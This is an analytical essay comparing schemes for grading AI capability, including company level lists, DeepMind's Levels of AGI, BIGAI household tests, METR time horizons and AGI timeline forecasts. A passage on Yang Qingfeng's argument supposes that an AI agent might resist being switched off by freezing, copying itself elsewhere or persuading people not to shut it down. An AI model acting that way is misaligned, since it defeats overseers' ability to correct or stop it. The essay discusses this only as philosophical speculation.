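To compare two agents of type No. 122, an assessor needs to know the size of each ability. The June 2025 paper proposes counting distinct states, so memory, for instance, is the number of states a store can be in. This measures capacity but not content, so a disk full of medical textbooks would get the same score as an identical disk full of random digits. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet determine the values precisely for most complex agents.

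### Whether language models are weak in output and control

The authors compare people and language models in a drawing. People have a balanced shape, while language models exceed the human average in input, memory and generation but show "severe collapse" in output and control. The authors call this pattern "High Cognition, Low Action". They state that the shapes are qualitative and not based on measurement, so the claim rests on the two reasons they give, that language models lack physical actuators and don't set their own goals.

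The first reason fits a chatbot that can only write replies. It fits the agents of late 2026 much less well, because they can run programs and change files, and the authors define output as altering the environment. The Claude system that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days built up its proof this way. "Collapse" is the wrong word for what such a system can do on a computer, though it still can't lift a cup without a robot.

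The authors define control as regulating the other four functions, and the agents do well here too. A project of that length requires a system to decide what to prove next and when to accept a result. The Qwen model that edited its own weights regulated its own operation directly, testing its changes and sometimes withdrawing them.

The main thing these agents lacked was a goal of their own, since people had set the task. Liu and colleagues treat this as a weakness of control, but their formula for control doesn't include where goals come from. They also say that the rules control follows can be built in from the start, as genes are, learned from outside, or worked out by the system itself. Training could give a language model built-in rules much as evolution gave people theirs. Liu and colleagues leave open whether control comes from within in AutoGPT, an early program that let a language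 model break a task into steps and carry them out.

Their June 2025 theory was less cautious, because it equated control with consciousness. An agent has "self-consciousness" if it follows commands that are built in or that it created, and "other-consciousness" if its commands come from outside. The paper classifies language models as other-conscious because their training data came from people. By the same criterion, a washing machine is self-conscious because it follows preset instructions, even though those also came from people.

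Recording control and the source of goals separately would be more useful for judging what an AI system might do. An agent that pursues an assigned goal for days and works around obstacles has a great deal of control but no goal of its own, so it scores 1 for control on the grid, the same as a pocket calculator.

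## How other schemes define a level

Liu's group replaced a single ranking with 243 types, but most other teams that classify AI systems still use a short list of levels. They disagree about what should move a system up a level. Some companies require it to do a new kind of work, such as acting without supervision. Google DeepMind requires it to outperform a larger share of skilled adults at each level, and a Beijing institute compares machines with young children. The same system can therefore be near the top of one list and near the bottom of another.

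### New kinds of work

OpenAI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba each rank AI by the most advanced kind of work it can do.

| Level | OpenAI (2024) | Zhipu AI (2024) | Alibaba (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Language | Emergence of intelligence |
| 2 | Reasoners | Reasoning | Autonomous action |
| 3 | Agents | Use of tools | Self-iteration |
| 4 | Innovators | Self-learning | – |
| 5 | Organizations | Investigation of scientific laws | – |

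OpenAI showed employees its list of levels in July 2024, Bloomberg reported. A reasoner, the second level, solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools. An agent can act for a user over several days. An innovator helps with invention, and an AI at the last level can do the work of an organization. At the time, OpenAI put its own technology at the first level, close to the second.

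Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, numbered its levels from L1 to L5. Its list and OpenAI's have conversation, reasoning and action in the same order, then diverge. A frozen model that proved an open conjecture would be an innovator on OpenAI's list. On Zhipu's, it would have something close to the ability that defines L5 but not the one that defines L4, because it can't update itself. Zhipu's levels are therefore not cumulative, and an assessor has to choose whether to grade a system by the highest ability it has or the first one it lacks.

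Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented three stages on 24 September 2025 at the company's Apsara conference in Hangzhou. 李 (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, gives their Chinese names as 智能涌现, 自主行动 and 自我迭代. The English names in the table come from a transcript of the speech, Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). In the first stage, AI learns from text people have put online. In the second, it uses and creates tools to pursue goals people set. Wu placed the industry in the second stage.

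In the third stage, AI must get raw data directly from the physical world instead of relying mostly on people's summaries, as it does now. Wu's example was a carmaker whose chief executive plans next year's model from customer surveys. He argued that an AI with all the underlying data from the vehicles could design a far better car. The AI must also learn by itself, which includes building its own training systems and upgrading its own architecture. Wu called the result an early form of superintelligence.

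Wu soon described the second stage differently. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives the text of a speech from 7 November 2025 in which he defined it as the transition toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He thought the industry was at the very beginning of this stage and that the third was "far in the future".

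Wu matched each stage with a relation to people, so that a system first learns from them, then assists them and then surpasses them. These relations need not come in that order. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games and surpassed the best players without assisting anyone. Wu could fairly reply that the stages are meant for general systems and that a Go program isn't one.

None of the three lists comes with a test or a pass mark, so each company decides for itself when its products have moved up a level. Wu also had a commercial reason to describe progress as a road to superintelligence, because the same speech presented Alibaba's plan to invest 380 billion yuan in AI infrastructure over three years.

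### Results compared with people's

In November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to tie levels to performance. Their "Levels of AGI" place systems on a grid by how well they perform and whether they are narrow (limited to one task or a small set of tasks) or general.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services in which people do the work |
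| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

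AlphaGo is at the second-highest narrow level in this grid, although Liu and colleagues ranked it below ordinary websites. That level reflects its skill at Go and doesn't imply that it can do anything else.

A general system has to reach the required percentile on most cognitive tasks. ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level in 2023 but did worse at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall. This rule stops excellent results on a few tasks from raising a system's level. It also makes the level depend on which tasks an assessor counts, and Morris and colleagues did not provide a fixed list of tasks or a benchmark.

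The percentiles are measured among adults who have the relevant skill, so they set a stricter standard than percentiles of all adults would. A translation program at the 50th percentile of people fluent in both languages would beat nearly everyone in a random sample of adults. Once a system beats every person, percentiles can't measure further improvement. Grade 5 of the seven-grade scale has a similar problem with systems that create.

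Morris and colleagues graded autonomy separately from capability, from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. A more capable system makes higher autonomy possible, but people decide how much to allow. A hospital could use a Virtuoso diagnostic program only as a consultant to its doctors, and the program would still be rated Virtuoso. The company lists combine capability and autonomy. OpenAI's third stage, for example, describes both what a system can do and how long people leave it alone.

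The grid's terms are widely used, though not always accurately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses them to chart a path from Emerging to Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at the first level of AGI, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes to them the view that current systems are "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of AGI.

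Google DeepMind's 2026 framework builds on the 2023 levels as a first step. It still compares machines with people but no longer assigns a single level. In it, Burnell and colleagues argue that a lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to govern well. Their comparison group is less select than the skilled adults used in 2023, so the same program could get a higher percentile in 2026 without improving.

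The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI separately in nine domains and assigns no overall level. Its AI Capability Indicators, from June 2025, cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each domain has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to the full human ability. The OECD put the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every domain.

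These ratings describe the state of the art across the field, so the manipulation rating may be based on a robot arm and the language rating on a chatbot, even though no machine combines the two abilities. The indicators also divide creativity into five levels, whereas the seven-grade scale records only whether a system creates.

### Household tasks and children's ages

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) tests AI in simulated homes. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argued that no fixed number of tasks can make a system general, because if 100 tasks aren't enough, 101 won't be either. The test therefore generates tasks without limit. A task is a pair of conditions, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where each φ is a set of situations that share certain features. For example, "fill the cup" starts in any situation where the cup is empty and ends in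 any where it is full. The software can produce new tasks by changing the objects, the room and the people in it.

An agent gets six levels from 1 to 5, one for each of five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and one for values. Clearing a table might need level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in movement and reasoning.

The values score measures an agent's values, which the standard intelligence model leaves out. Testers put the agent in a room without instructions and watch what it does. If a cup is on the edge of a table, for example, an agent whose values include safety should move it. This tests what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. The score's five levels run from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group.

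However, the rule for assigning a level is too generous. An agent gets the level of the hardest task it completes in each dimension, which works only on a cumulative scale, where an agent that can complete a task can also complete the easier ones. For reasoning, the rule may give a high level to a system that fails easier problems. The problem is worse for values, because an agent that completes a task about helping the community but ignores a danger to a child would still get the higher level.

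The team added a second way to classify progress in *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026). Its three stages are general abilities, which correspond roughly to human ages 0 to 6; specialized abilities; and application in industry and society. To find tasks for the first stage, the team asked parents about 124 behaviors and obtained 333 usable answers about children from three to six. The parents rated each behavior from −2 (can't do it at all) to 2 (does it completely). One behavior was warning a parent about water on the floor when a pile of books blocked the parent's view.

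The team then gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight tasks in a simulated home. Six-year-olds averaged more than 50 points out of 100 on every task. Some models matched them at packing a suitcase, but all four scored significantly lower on the other seven tasks, and lowest on building with blocks, doing jigsaw puzzles and cleaning a room.

Two features of the study weaken the comparison. The children's scores came mainly from parents' judgments, while researchers marked the models' performance by hand. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest observing children directly. They also removed tasks that are easy for machines, such as counting to ten, because these don't reveal a machine's stage of development. The resulting "cognitive age" is therefore based on tasks that machines do badly, and the same models would look older if the test included arithmetic and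 memory.

The order of the three stages is also a problem, because machines can evidently reach the second stage without passing through the first. The team considers general ability the foundation for specialized skill, as it is for a person. But AlphaGo, which the team gives as a typical specialized system, never had the general abilities of a small child.

BIGAI's results also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's o3 averages 22.88 on the household-task leaderboard in BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*. It scores 67.70, compared with 74.74 for people, on a ranking in BIGAI's *General Testing* that uses tasks generated to suit each new environment. A reader could conclude from the first score that o3 is very poor at household tasks and from the second that it is nearly as good as a person.

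### A formula that penalizes uneven results

The average for another OpenAI model, GPT-5, is 21.54 on the household tasks, but this conceals scores from 3.3 for understanding buttons to 69.1 for choosing gifts. Beijing's market regulator has published a standard that tries to deal with this. 北京市市场监督管理局's *家庭环境通用人工智能视觉心智能力测试规范* (2026) took effect on 1 September 2026 and covers AI's visual understanding in the home. BIGAI was among the organizations that drafted it, as were Peking University and Alibaba. It uses no levels. The score for handling varied tasks is

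T = μ − λσ,

where μ is the average accuracy over the types of task, σ is the standard deviation of those accuracies, and λ sets the size of the penalty, usually between 0.5 and 2.

The formula distinguishes systems that perform reliably across tasks from those that do well only at some. In the standard's example, one model averages 29.9% on the eight household tasks with a standard deviation of 12.7, so with λ = 1 it scores 17.2%. The children in the same table average 66.75% with a standard deviation of 12.1, which would give them 54.7%.

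But it can give a robot a lower score after it improves. A robot with 30% on all eight tasks scores 30%. If engineers raise one task to 100% and the other seven stay the same, the average rises to 38.75%, the standard deviation becomes 23.15, and the score falls to 15.6%. The improved robot does every task at least as well as before but gets about half the score. Applied to GPT-5's leaderboard results, the same calculation gives about 0.4 points out of 100, mainly because GPT-5 is so much better at choosing gifts than at anything else.

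The standard also scores which tasks an agent chooses when the agent gets no instructions. Half of this score normally depends on how closely the chosen tasks resemble a list of real household needs, and half on how many types of task the agent completes. Liu and colleagues wanted creative systems to "take the initiative", and this score is one way to measure something similar. But an agent that noticed a need missing from the list would get little credit for it.

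### Profiles in place of levels

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score an AI on ten abilities, worth ten points each, which they took from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed that theory from the results of human intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
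|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points, and 19 of them came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Three abilities didn't improve. Someone deciding whether to use GPT-5 as a tutor that remembers each pupil would learn more from its score of zero for memory storage than from the total.

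Because this scale averages scores across abilities, only a total of 100 means that a system has full marks in everything. A score of 90 could belong to a system that is slightly weak everywhere or to one that is perfect at nine abilities and can't form a lasting memory. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would expose the missing ability, but it would also hide the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, since both score zero for storage and would therefore total zero.

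*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of several definitions of AGI, rates the ten-ability definition highly for breadth. The abilities were fixed in advance, so a developer can't pass by choosing tasks that suit its product. The paper also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether answering prompts is enough and leaves out autonomous action. Two systems could have identical profiles even if one only answers questions and the other runs a project for a month.

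In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting effect on its surroundings, pursue goals in several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Systems that meet these requirements are graded threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy.

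A robot vacuum cleaner, which the seven-grade scale puts at grade 2, has intermediate coherence over time because it stores maps and cleaning history. It is also intermediate in autonomy, since it works alone and returns to its charger, but only at the threshold for interaction and goals. Learning is its weakest dimension. A personal assistant built on a language model is at the threshold for learning and intermediate in everything else. Their profiles show that both are weakest in learning, which would not be visible if the assistant were simply given a higher level.

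The boundary of the category is less clear. Bent excludes static expert systems, which are older programs that apply fixed rules, partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't one of the three minimum requirements, and the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent even though it can't improve with experience.

### Levels built from a profile

A third approach is to measure several abilities and require a minimum in each. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores an agent on each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. The agent reaches a level only if its score in every family passes the threshold. Excellent mathematics can't make up for poor memory, so a high level is a fairly strong guarantee. But a low level conveys very little. If memory storage were one of the families, GPT-4 and GPT-5 could both be at the lowest level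 despite the large difference between them.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which borrows its name from a ranking of civilizations by energy use, sets numerical conditions for five levels from AAI-0 to AAI-4. At AAI-1, an ordinary language-model agent must use at least three tools with a success rate of 60% or more under slightly changed conditions. AAI-2 is for systems that improve themselves. Their rate of improvement, κ, defined as the gain in capability per unit of resources, must stay above zero for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. AAI-3 requires improvement above a fixed rate in several domains.

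Like the seven-grade table, these conditions mix minimum requirements with exact descriptions. AAI-0 describes fixed automation and requires a system to have no ability to revise itself, so a system at AAI-2 doesn't meet that condition. The condition "κ above zero" also sets as low a bar for improvement as "f(C) above zero" does for creation.

These schemes also place self-improvement at very different levels, and OpenAI's list omits it. It begins at the third of five levels on the Kardashev-style scale, while *The Geometry of Benchmarks* reserves sustained self-improvement across varied tests for AAI-4. Zhipu puts self-learning fourth out of five, and Alibaba puts it last, where it marks the beginning of superintelligence.

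### One agent in every scheme

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max illustrates these differences. According to the company's announcement of 22 September 2026 (*Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*, LiveNews.co.nz), the model completed 33 self-improvement cycles in a month of fully automated runs. It designed the training process, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. Its score on an AI capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45.

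李 (2026) adds in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that people took no part in the cycles. The model also adapted software to a new Alibaba chip it had never seen, which raised the amount of text each running copy could process by 96%. In another project, it spent more than 60 hours working on one chip component from its specification, called design tools more than 10,000 times, and reduced the component's area by 42%. The five-point gain on the index came from self-improvement combined with other training methods, so it may be only partly the model's own work.

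| Scheme | Place of Qwen3.8-Max | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stages | Stage 3, with a case for stage 4 | It works unattended for days and improved a chip design |
| Zhipu's levels | L4 | It improves itself |
| Alibaba's stages | Stage 2 and half of stage 3 | It trains itself but lacks broad access to raw data from the physical world |
| Levels of AGI | At least Emerging AGI; the highest autonomy level during its run | A higher level needs a comparison with skilled adults on most tasks |
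| OECD indicators | A different level in each domain | Strong language can't raise its rating for manipulation |
| Tong Test | No level until it does household tasks | Work on chips and AI training doesn't count |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' definition | No total until it takes the ten sets of tests | Autonomous work earns no points |
| Kardashev-style scale | AAI-2, if an audit confirms it | At least a week of continuous improvement in one domain |
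| Bent's dimensions | Advanced in autonomy, disputed in learning | It ran its own training, but in separate rounds |

The company lists place the model highest because they grade a system by its most impressive achievement. The other schemes require evidence about many abilities, and a month of work on AI training and chips provides evidence about only a few. The schemes would place the model at different levels even if everyone agreed on the facts about it.

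Even within one scheme, the same achievement can qualify for two grades. Bent puts systems that learn in discrete rounds of training at the threshold, below those that learn while they work. Qwen3.8-Max improved over 33 such rounds, which would put it at the threshold. But it also designed its own training, a form of learning how to learn, which belongs to the advanced grade. Bent's example of an agent advanced in every dimension was a theoretical research system that planned its own experiments. A year later, Qwen3.8-Max was planning experiments on itself, though in a much narrower field.

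To reach a verdict under the Kardashev-style scheme, an auditor would need to know both the five-point gain and how much computing the 33 cycles used, because κ measures improvement per unit of resources. It is meant to identify systems that keep improving only because their owners keep spending more.

### What a single level is good for

Despite these objections, people keep using levels because they are convenient. "Stage 2" fits in a headline or a speech, and a manager who hears that AI has moved from answering questions to acting with tools knows roughly what has changed. A profile with ten scores requires more attention than most people will give it. Levels also give researchers a common goal, and disputes over a level can be useful if they make people state which abilities they mean.

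The case is strongest for systems with similar profiles, such as recent language models, and much weaker for a mixture of language models, household robots and Go programs. Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who welcomes standard tests as "useful tools to play with" but objects to treating them as definitive measurements. He thinks general intelligence is not defined as precisely as temperature or pressure.

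Level numbers give people a shared vocabulary only if they use the same list. "Level 3" means an agent in OpenAI's scheme, an expert in Google DeepMind's, and a self-improving AI on the way to superintelligence in Alibaba's. A description such as "works unattended for three days" is safer than a number because it means the same thing on every list.

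## Whether levels help to forecast AI

Forecasting that AI will reach a certain level by a certain date requires three things. The first is a test that determines whether a system has reached the level. The second is a known order of levels, so that a system's present level is evidence about what comes next. The third is a measure of how far the system is from the level, without which nobody can estimate when it will get there.

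### The three curves of 2017

Liu and colleagues sketched the possible results of yearly AI IQ tests on a graph without dates or scores. Curve B, for people, rises slowly. The graph shows two possible curves for AI, A, which crosses B, and C, which approaches B but never crosses it.

The paper has results from only two years, 2014 and 2016, which are too few to distinguish curve A from curve C. Google's score rose from 26.5 to 47.28 in that time. If it kept gaining 10.39 points a year, it would pass the 18-year-old's score of 97 in late 2020, as on curve A. But the two results also fit a score that closes 29% of the remaining gap every two years and never reaches 97, as on curve C. By 2018 the score would be about 68 on curve A and 62 on curve C, a difference of roughly two questions on the creation subtests. The human curve is even less certain, because the team tested people only in 2014.

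More years of testing could refute curve C, if a machine scored above the human curve, but they couldn't prove it. Even if every machine scored below the human curve for fifty years, one could still cross it the year after. The AI IQ also stops at 100, three points above the 18-year-old's score, so the score of a machine far more capable than people would level off almost where curve C does. A chart of grades would be even less informative, because people and every system that creates share grade 5.

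### The Survival Game

A later Chinese scheme does produce dates. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025), by Zhan, Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Renmin University of China, defines three levels of intelligence by how many times a system fails before it succeeds. The paper explains its test, the Survival Game, with a story about natural selection. The members of a species line up outside a room. Each one goes in and answers a question, and vanishes if the answer is wrong. The species survives if any member answers correctly before the line runs out.

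X is the number of failures before the first success. It varies from one question to the next, so the level depends on both its average and its variance, or how widely it is spread. X is always finite, because even random guessing would eventually produce the right answer. But trying every possibility would take too long in practice, so Zhan and colleagues treat the number of attempts required as infinite.

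| Level | Average number of failures | Variance | Decay rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Infinite | Infinite | 2 or less |
| Capable | Finite | Infinite | Above 2, up to 3 |
| Autonomous | Finite | Finite | Above 3 |

The decay rate describes how quickly long runs of failure become rare. Suppose the probability of x failures is proportional to x^−α when x is large. The average number of failures is then a sum of terms proportional to x · x^−α, which is finite only if α is above 2. The variance depends on a sum of terms proportional to x² · x^−α, which is finite only if α is above 3. At α = 3, a run of failures ten times as long is a thousand times rarer. A system at the Autonomous Level can find solutions reliably without too many failures, so it can work and learn from its own successes without supervision.

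Zhan and colleagues counted failures from a language model's word scores instead of letting the systems try repeatedly. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. The team gave a model the question and the beginning of a human-written answer, then counted as a failure each word that the model scored above the one the human had written next. For the projections, they plotted how often each failure count between 10 and 100 occurred, with both axes logarithmic, and took the decay rate from the slope.

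Systems scored high only on the simplest task, recognizing handwritten digits, where a program designed for images came close to the Autonomous Level and a basic one was at the Limited Level. Models that matched pictures to descriptions had decay rates of around 1.7 or lower, and those of recommendation systems were below 1. Language models with up to 72 billion parameters approached the Capable Level in code and competition mathematics but were at the Limited Level in everything else, including school arithmetic.

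Larger models had higher decay rates. Across about seven sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, plotting decay rate against model size on logarithmic axes gave a roughly straight line. Zhan and colleagues extended the line to α = 3 to estimate the size a model would need. They assumed that the largest model anyone could train in 2025 would have a trillion parameters, and that this limit would double every 18 months, in line with Moore's law.

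| Language task | Parameters needed for the Autonomous Level | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law and code | 10^18 | About 30 years |
| Knowledge questions, patents, medical and academic papers | 10^21 | About 40 years |
| General text from the Internet | 10^26 | About 70 years |

Thirty doublings take 45 years, so the middle figure is a little low. The processors needed just to load the largest of these models would cost 40 million times Apple's market value in February 2025.

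Zhan and colleagues attribute these enormous numbers to a property of human tasks that they call criticality. A small change in a question can require a completely different answer, as when one detail turns manslaughter into murder, so memorized answers help little. They compare this to a sandpile in which one more grain may set off an avalanche. In their simulations, avalanche sizes follow the same kind of distribution as the models' failures, and they conclude that the models imitate answers without understanding the task. The match is weak evidence for that conclusion because, as they acknowledge, physicists have also found criticality in earthquakes, forest fires and proteins, so it doesn't show what goes on inside a language model.

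### Testing the projection

The projection for mathematics failed quickly. Zhan and colleagues expected reliable mathematics to need models a million times larger than any that existed, which they projected for about 2055. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem came 21 months after the paper, when, by the paper's own rule, the largest trainable model would have only slightly more than doubled in size.

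One cause is that the projection assumes only model size changes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the recent gains in code and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the ones that work. Zhan and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning is too inefficient for systems that almost never succeed, and that it had begun to work in mathematics and code because models were near the Capable Level there, but they did not include this in their projection. The data also cover a narrow range for such a long extrapolation. The largest Qwen model is 144 times the size of the smallest, and the line for general text extends to models more than 10^15 times larger still. Zhan and colleagues saw that some of the curves were already bending downward, and they called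 the straight line optimistic.

A defender could correctly reply that the proofs don't show that any model has reached the Autonomous Level, because the test measures something else, but this is the more serious problem. A model that proves a theorem in its own words fails the test whenever its next word differs from the human author's. The approximation works only if the number of failures before any solution is proportional to the number before one particular solution, and Zhan and colleagues write that they have not verified this. Scoring models on whether they match the author's next word also explains the strange finding that they do better at competition problems than at adding two numbers. For the competition problems, a model had to continue a written solution, much of which is predictable, whereas for the sums it had to produce the number itself.

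The levels are flawed even without the approximation. In a multiple-choice test with ten options, nobody can fail more than nine times before succeeding, so the average and variance are finite even for a blind guesser. Yet the team put language models at the Limited Level on such a test. Conversely, a single question that a system never solves makes its average number of failures infinite. A system that solves 99 problems out of 100 at the first attempt and never solves the last one is therefore Limited. Most people would prefer it to a system that needs a thousand attempts at every problem, but that second system has a finite average and no variance, so it is Autonomous as long as there are far more than a thousand possible answers.

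The Survival Game meets all three requirements, with a test, an order and a measure of distance, but it still produced a poor forecast. A level also has to measure what the forecast is about.

### Yang Qingfeng's objection to a continuous climb

Forecasting by extending a line into the future assumes that there is a single line to extend. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, rejects this assumption in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), an article in the journal *Social Sciences in China* that criticizes what it calls the continuity view of AI. The view has four forms. The first is a sequence of AI types from narrow through general to superintelligent. The second is a rise in machine ability from imitating people to matching and then surpassing them. The third is a ladder to general intelligence, with programmable computers on the first rung and instruction-tuned language models on the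 sixth. The fourth is the idea that superintelligence is the last stage of one long evolution.

Yang compares the real history to a rock that has cracked but not split apart, and identifies three kinds of break. The technical break comes when a tool becomes an agent, and the philosophical one when an AI becomes a knower in its own right, with knowledge that doesn't come from human experience. The third break concerns existence. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang had called AI an "upgrade" of existence, meaning a technology that opens up new ways of living. Yang thinks superintelligence would instead be a "leap", an idea borrowed from Kierkegaard's leap of faith. People can trust a tool under certain conditions, but perhaps they could only trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God.

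Switching a machine off is the most concrete example of how an agent differs from a tool. Nobody owes a hammer an explanation before throwing it away, and a hammer can't resist. An AI that had become an agent might freeze, copy itself elsewhere or try to talk people out of shutting it down. Yet the system before and after this change could be neighboring points on a chart of test scores.

The objection applies to one part of the seven-grade scale, the ability it calls mastery. The scale uses this term for both a washing machine's program and a person's memory, and treats the difference between them as one of amount. Yang argues that AI stores and encodes information but doesn't remember, so using the same word for both hides a difference in kind.

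But levels don't have to assume smooth progress. An ordinal scale doesn't measure the distance between levels, so one step could take a century and another a week. The seven-grade scale even has a built-in break, since creation is either zero or not. Yang's argument is a bigger problem for people who extend trend lines. It would be more useful to them if it included a test for each break, but the article offers little that an observer could check apart from the example of switching a machine off. Yang describes the article as philosophical speculation about future possibilities, not an attempt to prove that general intelligence or superintelligence will come.

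### Time horizons

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that ordinary tests are hard to use for long-range forecasts because nobody has yet written one hard enough for the systems of 2035. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), got around this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so one scale can cover many tests.

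METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals do each task, mostly in software, machine learning or computer security, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, and if β is 1, a task four times as long has a chance of one in five.

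AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for two hours. A system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

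Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. They now double about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Time horizons have become harder to measure as models improve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported in January that even its enlarged task set had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, therefore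 added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Models did poorly on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast from the time-horizon trend is therefore most reliable for work that a computer can check.

### Equal steps

A system with a ten-hour time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a five-hour horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,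 though both are tenfold increases.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) extends the objection to all measures of AI capability, arguing that none of them has equal steps, as Celsius does. Only a scale with equal steps could show whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. On this view, time horizons and test scores are closer than their smooth curves suggest to Stevens's example of mineral hardness, a scale that gives only a rank order.

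The same difficulty affects capability indexes, which combine many tests into one score, such as the ECI published by the research group Epoch AI. METR used a similar internal index, the AECI, when it spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the yearly gain of Anthropic's models on this index rose from about 15 points to about 29 in October 2025, or 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling. The size of the acceleration therefore depends on how METR spaces the points on its scale, although scores rose faster than before under every set of assumptions.

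### Milestones tied to tasks

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the most discussed forecast of late 2026, uses this estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that rate by November at less than 4%.

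They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown in development. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

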